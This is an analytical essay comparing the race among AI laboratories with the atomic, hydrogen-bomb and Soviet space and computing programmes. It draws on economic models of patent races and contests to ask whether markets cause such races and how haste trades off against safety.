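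In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it needed to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and created a "capped-profit" company to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which stayed in control. The company was still willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. In 2023, OpenAI still presented the charter clause and the cap as protections against racing and against deploying something dangerous for profit.

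Competition later weakened both the cap and the promise to step aside. Altman said in 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but that it no longer looked that way. OpenAI published a new statement of principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that it did not mention stepping aside. In the statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on the company's website that June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise. However, the emphasis had moved from one laboratory dropping out to several slowing down together, which is closer to the approach supported by the trust-dilemma models but requires the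 rivals to agree.

### Anthropic, ChatGPT and Google's response

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They had lost confidence in OpenAI and wanted a laboratory that put more weight on safety. They thought such a laboratory could pull others towards better practice, an idea they called a "race to the top". Like OpenAI's founders, who had distrusted Google, they were worried about a race and responded by adding a competitor to it.

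Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. The company said the following year that it had used the model for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the chatbot boom by several months at most, because OpenAI went ahead with its own release. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a firm that slows down alone achieves little for the same reason.

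Google had also built a conversational model and kept it from the public. Its reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest example of racing among these companies, because its pace visibly changed in response to a rival. Mallaby proposed the biography to Hassabis in the week ChatGPT went viral, and according to TBPN Digest (2026), Hassabis replied, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." Google released its own chatbot within months and merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, in April 2023. The company had an obvious commercial reason to respond, since people might ask a chatbot questions they used to type into its search engine. But Mallaby also thought that Hassabis, who fantasised about retiring to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was too competitive to leave the race.

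Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini model pushed OpenAI into a "code red" of its own late in 2025, and that Altman postponed advertising and other products so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI sped up that work without obviously giving up safety. There is some evidence that it had given up safety earlier. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But his complaint was about commercial priorities, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI would have done without competitors.

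### The economics of patent races

The contest among AI laboratories resembles a patent race, in which several firms pay for research but only the first to succeed gets the patent. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that such firms can jointly spend too much. When a firm sets its research budget, it counts both the gain from inventing sooner, which benefits society, and the gain from taking the patent from a rival, which doesn't.

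Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, found that each firm spends less on research when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption, about how firms pay for their research, and found the reverse.

In a simplified example, the prize is worth 100, there is no interest, and a success rate of h per year costs 100h², so doubling the chance of success in any short period quadruples the cost. In Loury's version, a firm pays this once, at the start. Its chance of winning is its own success rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates, and with n identical firms, each does best by spending 100(n − 1)/(2n²). In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm pays the cost every year until one of them wins, and its best annual budget is 100 × ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))².

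| How firms pay | Each firm's spending with two firms | Each firm's spending with five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 12.5 | 8 |
| Every year until someone wins | 11 a year | 20 a year |

If a firm must pay in advance, extra rivals lower its chance of getting a return, so it spends less, although total spending still rises from 25 to 40. If it pays as it goes, extra rivals mean the contest will probably end sooner. The firm then expects to keep up a high budget for less time and to have fewer chances to win, so it spends faster. Loury also concluded that free entry can attract more firms than is best for society when research is more productive on a larger scale, and Lee and Wilde did not overturn this.

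AI laboratories' salaries and short rentals of computing power fit Lee and Wilde's assumption, while their data centres and long leases fit Loury's. Since ChatGPT's release, both the number of serious competitors and the spending of each have risen, as Lee and Wilde would predict. However, investors also came to believe that the prize was much larger, which would have raised spending in either model.

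Another model, the all-pay contest, helps explain why so few companies compete at the frontier. Every entrant pays, but only the winner gets the prize. When economists apply this model to AGI, a team's chance of success is ax/(b + x + y), where x is its own effort, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology could give it, and b is the difficulty of the research. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs c, the team's competitive strength is a/c − b. Suppose each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. The strongest team then increases its effort until it only breaks even. Any weaker team would expect to lose money by competing, so the others stay out.

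This result changes if the strongest team wants profit. Suppose the stronger team's chance of success can reach at most 80% and the weaker team's at most 60%, with b = 0.1 and c = 1 for both. If both teams care mainly about winning, the stronger one spends 0.7 and competes alone. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it cuts its spending to 0.15 and the weaker one enters with 0.35. Total spending falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the weaker team is now more likely to succeed. So, at least in this model, the profit motive slows the contest and lets mission-driven teams enter. A prize for partial success raises spending again, and AI companies have one because they can sell models that are well short of AGI.

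### What the market contributed

The best argument for blaming markets is the amount of money they supplied. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). In January 2018, Brockman reported that some people were willing to donate but that there was a "very large appetite" for investment. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, told Fortune (2026) that when Musk withheld money, "There was no other source." Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That round raised roughly 900 times as much as OpenAI had received in donations.

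Spending on this scale puts pressure on a company to keep growing. OpenAI's long-term infrastructure commitments came to $1.15 trillion by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, more than nine times what it had raised in March, and it would still owe the money if it decided to pause. Investors' expectations add to this pressure. Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April 2026, as Desmarais noted, a price that makes sense only if investors expect very large profits later. DeepMind can rely on Google's cash, as Axios pointed out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep persuading outsiders to fund them.

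Markets also made it easier to enter the race. A founder who left one laboratory could find investors for another, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021 and Musk did with xAI in 2023. Government officials who lost an argument over safety could hardly have set up a rival ministry. No government had a comparable programme to build AGI when DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started, although many could easily have afforded OpenAI's early budget. Brockman's plan in July 2017 was for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later, with question marks in place of a date. By the rough test that Foote proposed for evolution, the long delay before any state began to race suggests that this race depended on particular institutions.

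The order of events is some evidence against the market claim, however. OpenAI was matching DeepMind's salaries more than three years before it set up a company for outside investors, and it sought those investors because its founders thought they would otherwise fall behind. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that DeepMind was frightening only because it had Google's advertising profits behind it, and that a bidding war for researchers is a clear example of a market. Markets probably explain most of the race's scale and much of its speed, but the founders' wish to reach AGI before somebody worse did doesn't seem to have come from investors. States may have lacked programmes of their own simply because hardly any officials in 2015 thought AGI was possible soon.

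### Whether there is a race to win

Talk of an AI race may have helped to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes cutting corners on safety seem necessary and cooperation seem naive. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence about China gave little support to the idea that it was racing the United States to build superintelligence, but that acting as though the race existed could start one.

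The founding of OpenAI fits this argument quite well. Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI, and Musk preferred to overestimate competitors, so they joined a race that had barely started. They wrote this privately to each other, which suggests that they believed it and weren't just looking for an excuse to avoid regulation. But talk of a race explains much less of what happened after 2022. Google hurried because millions of people were using a rival's product, which it would have noticed even if nobody had called the situation a race.

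In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander raises the more basic objection that no country "won" electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has a somewhat worse version.

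This argument is persuasive about countries but less so about companies. A car maker could go bankrupt in a contest that left its country no weaker, so its managers had good reason to hurry. Competitors can race without a finishing line if they believe a rival's success will hurt them.

AI may be an exception even for countries. Alexander allowed for one if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a six-month lead could then quickly become overwhelming, though he was sceptical that this would happen while computing power remained a bottleneck. He allowed for another if some developers learn how to make powerful AI safe and others don't care to. In that case, he thought the careful developers should try to build it first, which is close to Anthropic's reason for existing.

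Alexander mainly criticizes people who dismiss the dangers of AI on the grounds that it is just another technology, but refuse any delay because losing the race would be a disaster. The founders of OpenAI were at least consistent on this point, since they thought AGI could be both decisive and deadly. But if they were right, they had as much reason to be careful as to be quick. Brockman acknowledged this in a January 2018 email to Musk, writing "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and in the same email proposed expanding OpenAI to 900 people by the end of 2020.

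## The atomic bomb in the United States and the Soviet Union

Like OpenAI's founders, the people who started the American atomic bomb programme overestimated a rival, Nazi Germany. The Soviet programme became urgent once the American one had succeeded. Neither programme had investors to satisfy or a product to sell, so they are a good test of whether states race without market pressure.

### The race against Germany

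In January 1939, physicists in the United States learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been looking for such a reaction for years and wanted physicists to keep the work secret. British colleagues had earlier found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976).

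Szilard's fear of Germany was reasonable. In April 1939 the Hamburg physicist Paul Harteck told the German military that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage". According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, a group of German scholars founded the Uranium Club on 29 April to coordinate their research. Szilard took the initiative in alerting President Roosevelt later that year. Less than four months passed between the news of fission and the first official committee. By Foote's rough measure, a lag that short suggests that a race was close to inevitable, at least in a Europe about to go to war.

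The bomb looked impractical until 1940, when two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that it would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. The historian David Holloway recounts this in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A British government committee called MAUD checked the calculation and reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb might take two or three years. Churchill decided to build one, and in October Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to explore it. In the summer of 1942 the US Army took over the American work, later called the Manhattan Project, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. By the end of the year, Roosevelt had approved full-scale factories. The chemical company DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington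 State, for its costs plus one dollar.

By then the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought he wasn't serious. Historians still argue whether Heisenberg misjudged how much uranium a bomb required or wasn't eager to build one. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

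The United States was therefore speeding up its work on the bomb just as Germany gave up, but American leaders didn't know this. Houghton's study of American atomic intelligence found that until 1944 they believed Germany was well ahead. British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that this was wrong. They made no great effort to warn their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did say, according to a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994).

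Groves sent an intelligence team, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents proving that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. This was eight months before the first American test, as the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts. The American programme didn't slow down, and U.S. forces began to keep nuclear materials from the Soviet Union, still an ally. According to Holloway, they removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany assigned to Soviet occupation, and Groves had a uranium plant near Berlin bombed.

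### Rotblat and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. In March 1944, over dinner at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he was sure of the meaning, though not of the exact words. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. The security service accused him of spying in a dossier that he easily refuted, and forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

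According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. Many of the others had also joined because of Germany. When Rotblat asked some of them why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

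Fear of Germany explains why the programme started in a hurry, but not why it continued. If competition with Germany had been the only motive, work should have slowed in November 1944. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and the Manhattan Project by then had factories, thousands of scientists absorbed in their work and a commander who already had another rival in mind.

### From Flerov's letter to the first Soviet test

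Soviet physicists had been thinking about a bomb for almost as long. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, estimated before the German invasion that it would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They relied on an article that Peierls had published in 1940, which was also the basis for his secret memorandum with Frisch. In February 1941, against the advice of leading scientists in Moscow, the physicist V.A. Maslov asked for a military nuclear programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941). The invasion that June ended nearly all the research.

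Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. Szilard had wanted this silence to keep Germany behind, but it led Flerov to conclude, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. The New York Review of Books tells this story in a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, and adds that it isn't clear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

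Soviet intelligence already knew much more than Flerov did. An agent in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), and the MAUD report itself reached Moscow in October. Nobody acted on either report. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the information was a trap. In September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work reached Stalin, he ordered a small project to find out whether a bomb was possible.

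Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted that the bomb would help win the war. In *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria requesting additional support*, he called the Soviet effort "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the enormous effort abroad. The archive dates the letter to 1946, but its contents point to 1944. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400. For almost four years, the Soviet leadership had good evidence that rivals were building a bomb and made little attempt to catch up.

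This changed within weeks in the summer of 1945. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest but told his advisers to "hurry things up", according to the Nuclear Museum. Holloway thinks the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August still shocked him. Two weeks later Stalin signed an order of the State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a nine-member Special Committee, which controlled all the work on the bomb. No other organisation could interfere or even ask for information. Stalin also told Beria to organise spying on foreign bombs and uranium industries.

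In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov, the lead scientist of the Soviet atomic project, to work "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. Kurchatov's notes on the discussion (Kurchatov, 1946) also record a promise that several thousand people could live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The scientists also had reason to fear failure, and they later told a story that Beria had listed who would be imprisoned and who would be shot if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how they understood their position. The planned economy used privileges and fear in place of the hope of profit, and it could move resources on a scale that no company could match. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, yet by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the project, about 200,000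 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

Stalin's reasons don't quite fit the security dilemma, because by Holloway's account he did not expect a war soon. He thought one might come in twenty or thirty years, and in the meantime he wanted to stop the United States from using its monopoly to get its way in negotiations. The two governments hardly discussed the bomb. Truman's advisers had recommended telling Stalin about it and proposing talks on how to handle it after the war, but Truman gave only the vague hint at Potsdam. Holloway believes that openness might have reduced the mistrust, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

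Kurchatov and Khariton had their own ideas for a bomb but copied the American plutonium design because it was the quickest way to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had described the design in detail. According to the Carnegie Council (2010), Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and the Soviet Union tested one about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949. Soviet leaders considered it two years late, but Houghton reports that American experts had not expected it before 1953.

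The Soviet project is strong evidence against the claim that such races are a product of market capitalism, because a state with no shareholders rushed to catch a rival. It is weaker evidence about who would start a race, since Stalin made the bomb a priority only after a capitalist country had used one. But Britain and the United States began their own projects out of fear of Germany, not for profit, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar for its work on the American bomb.

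### The costs of speed

Much of the Soviet plutonium came from Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals whose first reactor started up in June 1948. According to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009), Mayak discharged over 100 petabecquerels of radioactive waste into the Techa River between 1949 and 1956. One petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second. About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream, and many drank the water and cooked with it.

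The authorities moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1960, after those people had received most of their radiation dose. Average doses in the settlements ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts. People ordinarily get two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources, so residents of the worst-affected village received several centuries' worth within a few years. The Soviet government had adopted general radiation safety rules in 1948, so the managers at Mayak could not claim to know nothing about the danger.

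Standring and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the discharge occurred between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first Soviet test had succeeded, so haste to test a first bomb does not easily explain the pollution. By then the Soviet Union was building a stockpile against a much larger American one. Competitive pressure can evidently last for years after a rival has finished first.

The project's speed also harmed workers at Mayak, and epidemiologists are still studying cancer deaths among them, as *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* shows. Holloway recounts that Beria, worried about fraud, asked Anatoly Alexandrov, a physicist at the plant, how he could be sure that a piece of metal was really plutonium. Alexandrov invited him to feel how warm it was, and neither man seems to have mentioned safety.

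American managers also accepted harm to their own citizens. Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air, most heavily in its first years, when operators processed spent fuel before much of the iodine had decayed. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, says that during the war the Manhattan Project treated biology mainly as support for industrial health and safety. The commission, which took over the weapons programme from the Army, got its first director of biology and medicine only in October 1947, nearly three years after Hanford began making plutonium.

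These records count against Garrison Lovely's argument that governments have more reason than firms to prevent disasters because governments bear the consequences. The villagers on the Techa bore the consequences, and they could neither vote out the government nor sue it. Secrecy also kept families near Hanford from objecting, although they lived in a democracy. A government has a strong reason to protect its citizens only if they can find out what it is doing and hold it accountable.

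### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949 the United States had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This decision is better evidence about racing outside a war, because the country was at peace and had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. In the Super, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding deuterium makes the explosion bigger, so the bomb's power is limited only by what a plane or ship can carry.

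Two months after the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about building a hydrogen bomb. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They feared it would become "a weapon of genocide" and doubted that it would add much to American security. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from trying to build their own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs.

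Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Neither group proposed leaving the arms race. The same report recommended more work on battlefield weapons and studies of how to make more material for ordinary atomic bombs, so the case for restraint depended partly on a large American lead.

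This disagreement reflected different beliefs about the payoffs. The majority thought that holding back was best whatever the Soviets did, as it is for states in the "safe harmony" region of the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues. For Fermi and Rabi, the decision was closer to a trust dilemma. Gordon Dean, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners, worried most that the Soviet Union would gain "a potential monopoly" if only the United States held back. Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly first and go ahead if they refused. Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb in their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), although all five agreed that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the United States.

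On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His stated reason was that the country had to be able to defend itself against any possible aggressor (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

Soviet scientists were already studying the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on it in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the first Soviet atomic test, and he still did nothing for five months after it succeeded. When news of Truman's decision arrived, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end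 of February. In a covering letter that Holloway quotes, Beria admitted that the hydrogen bomb would be difficult and expensive, but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it.

The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme, but not that American restraint would have stopped it. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it either way. Sakharov later risked his freedom to criticise the Soviet government, so he had little reason to flatter Truman. But in 1949 he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and his opinion is weaker evidence than the date Beria acted. His opinion is consistent with that date if Stalin would have built the bomb anyway, but more slowly.

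Even that might have been an acceptable outcome for the United States. It tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb of a comparable design, at 1.6 megatons, three years later. Truman had to make his decision without knowing those dates. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right and that following its advice would almost certainly not have led to disaster.

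Scientists on both sides justified the work in nearly the same way. In AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov describes an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". Von Hippel (2017) notes that he, like his American counterparts, pointed to the danger of leaving the other country with a monopoly. Dean had made the same argument, and it persuaded people in both a market democracy and a communist dictatorship. Truman never offered Stalin the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, so nobody found out whether a promise from the other side could have answered that argument.

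## Rockets and computers in the Soviet planned economy

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. But in January 1970 it had only about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). The same Party leaders and planners were responsible for both technologies, so the lack of a market cannot by itself explain why the country raced in one and fell behind in the other.

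### How the design bureaus competed

Soviet rocket designers competed with one another for state support rather than for customers. A bureau's chief designer would propose a project to the ministries, the armed forces and the Party leadership. If enough of them supported it, the leadership issued a decree that set a deadline and specified what factories and other bureaus had to supply. A designer who delivered got more staff and a better chance of winning the next decree. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist who envied these advantages, recalled in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that Korolev and Kurchatov paid higher salaries and could quickly create posts for members of the Academy of Sciences.

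Sergei Korolev built the R-7, the missile that launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The R-7 took hours to prepare, so the army preferred Mikhail Yangel's missiles, whose propellants could stay in the tanks. Vladimir Chelomei, who had worked on cruise missiles for the navy, hired Khrushchev's son Sergei in 1958 and was soon winning orders for rockets and spacecraft. Valentin Glushko made engines for the others, so a quarrel with him could delay a whole project. When Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen for his Moon rocket, the N1, Glushko insisted on storable but poisonous propellants and refused to build the engines. Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mainly made aircraft engines.

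Most of the prizes in this rivalry existed because the Soviet leadership wanted to match or beat the United States. Korolev used American plans for a satellite, announced in 1955, to argue for one of his own. When his scientific satellite fell behind schedule, he replaced it with a simple metal sphere to launch before the Americans.

According to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), Sputnik was meant as a modest contribution to an international study of the Earth, and its political effect surprised everyone. Once Soviet leaders saw how alarmed Americans were, they ordered more launches, and within a month they had put a dog in orbit. A planned economy therefore made the first public move in the space race. This counts against the view that a race needs a capitalist country to start it, although Korolev had been trying to beat an American plan.

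Sergei Khrushchev later explained the early Soviet lead in missiles by saying "we were in a great hurry, while they were not." Erickson (2018) quotes this remark in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* and adds that Soviet engineers chose simple, available parts in order to be first. This gave them a series of quick successes but didn't prepare them for a Moon landing.

### The divided Moon programme

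President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. The Soviet leadership did not approve one of its own until August 1964. It wanted cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968, around the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei, each using his own rocket. Chelomei lost his protector when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Korolev took over the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon, but it still needed Chelomei's Proton rocket.

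American companies also competed for work on the Apollo Moon programme, but mostly before NASA awarded the contracts. After that, they worked on a single design under NASA's direction. Erickson considers this the decisive difference, because Soviet designers kept fighting for resources while they were building. Vasily Mishin, who succeeded Korolev in 1966, also blamed the system, but for having too little competition of the right kind. He wanted designers to submit rival proposals openly and independent experts to choose between them.

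A smaller budget is a simpler explanation. The Soviet Union spent about twice as large a share of its national income on space as the United States did, but the American economy was so much larger that NASA still had far more to spend. Mishin also had a personal reason to blame the system, since he was in charge when the N1 failed.

The N1 was about as tall as NASA's Saturn V and had more thrust at lift-off, but it could carry less into orbit than the Saturn V's 130 tonnes. Engineers raised the N1's planned payload from 75 to 95 tonnes, but heavy Soviet electronics used up some of that. The engineers cut the crew from three to two and left the landing pilot only 25 seconds to choose a site.

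The first stage had 30 engines. Explosive charges opened some of their valves, which could not close again, so an engine fired on the ground could not fly. Engineers tested a sample from each batch and flew the others untested. They never fired the complete first stage on the ground either, because building a big enough test stand would have taken too much time and money. NASA did fire the complete first stage of the Saturn V on the ground before flying it.

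All four N1 launches failed. In February 1969, the control system wrongly shut down two engines within seconds of lift-off, and the rest stopped about a minute later. In July, an engine exploded just above the pad, and the rocket fell back and wrecked the launch complex. The third rocket rolled out of control in June 1971. The fourth broke apart in November 1972, shortly before its first stage would have finished burning. Ground firings would probably have exposed the faults in the engines and control system, but not the roll, which came from the way air and exhaust moved around the rocket in flight. The programme probably sacrificed care for speed by skipping these tests, although a poorer programme might have skipped them even without a deadline.

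Each side changed its plans in response to news of the other. In 1968, hints from the CIA that cosmonauts might soon fly around the Moon encouraged NASA to send Apollo 8 there that December. Nikolay Kamanin, the officer who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote that he and his colleagues were "haunted by U.S. intentions". On 8 January 1969, about two weeks after Apollo 8 reached the Moon, the Soviet leadership ordered faster work on a robotic probe that could bring back lunar soil before Americans landed. One attempt failed in June. Another probe, Luna 15, was orbiting the Moon when Apollo 11 landed in July, and it crashed two hours before the astronauts were due to leave.

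Soviet officials then said that robots had been the better choice, though Kamanin admitted in his diary that no automatic machine could match Apollo 8. The Soviets moved on to space stations. Glushko, a rival designer who had refused to build the N1's engines, replaced Mishin in 1974 and stopped work on the rocket.

### Deadlines and accidents

The worst accident of the period involved Yangel's R-16 missile. In 1960 the Soviet Union had only a few launch pads for the R-7, and Khrushchev wanted a missile that crews could fire at short notice. Korolev was developing a competing missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted the first R-16 test before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November.

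The rocket developed faults on 23 October, after crews had filled its tanks. Draining it would have delayed the test by weeks, so engineers repaired it where it stood, while Nedelin sat on a chair close by. The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset part of the control system, and the second-stage engine ignited above the full tanks of the first stage. The explosion killed Nedelin and many others, with estimates of the total ranging from about 75 to 126. A fault in the electrical design started the engine. The deadline better explains why so many people died, since they were working around a fuelled rocket to avoid a delay.

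Voskhod is a clearer case of giving up safety to be first, although nobody died. In October 1964, three men went into orbit in a capsule adapted from a one-person design. It had no room for ejection seats or spacesuits, and the crew could not have escaped if the rocket had failed just after lift-off. The main purpose was to fly a crew before NASA's two-man Gemini did. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev demanded this or Korolev offered it. In March 1965, five days before the first crewed Gemini flight, Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk from Voskhod 2. His suit swelled so much that he had to let out some of its air to get back inside.

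Managers launched Soyuz 1 with a pilot aboard in April 1967, although all three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone wrong. The leadership wanted achievements to celebrate that year. The pilot, Vladimir Komarov, was supposed to meet a second crew in orbit, but a solar panel failed to open and controllers brought him home early. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The earlier tests had not revealed the parachute fault, and another test might have missed it too. A popular story that engineers listed 203 defects before the launch depends on one man's recollection, and historians doubt it.

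Three months before Komarov's death, a fire killed three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, during a launch-pad rehearsal for the mission NASA later named Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pressurised pure oxygen, the cabin contained flammable material, and the hatch opened inwards. Investigators never identified the exact source of the spark, but they criticised the wiring and quality control. NASA was hurrying to meet Kennedy's deadline, but it had also used pure oxygen safely in earlier spacecraft, so overconfidence is at least as good an explanation as haste.

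NASA flew nobody for about 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and the Soviet Union flew nobody for 18 months after Komarov died. Both programmes could stop flying crews when a spacecraft had obviously failed, even in the middle of a race. They differed much more in what they told the public. Congress questioned NASA's managers in open hearings, while Soviet officials announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and didn't admit the truth until 1989. A Soviet manager who risked other people's lives had little reason to worry about what voters or newspapers would say.

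### Glushkov's national network

Glushkov directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and many Soviet scientists hoped to apply it to the whole economy. In the early 1960s, Glushkov began designing a national computer network called the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to some 200 regional centres and thousands of terminals in factories, and planners would use the data to direct production. As the historian Loren Graham (2016) explains, they hoped linked computers could manage an economy too complex for people in Moscow offices. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments.

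The plan frightened American officials more than it impressed Soviet ones. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how the CIA set up a branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics, and how Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned in October 1962 that if America went on neglecting the field, "we are finished". In 1964 the CIA reported that architects were drawing up plans for the network's headquarters. But the Moscow institute responsible for the economic research worked in a few crowded rooms and had no computer until 1967, when it installed its first one in a local high school. When Kennedy's science adviser visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

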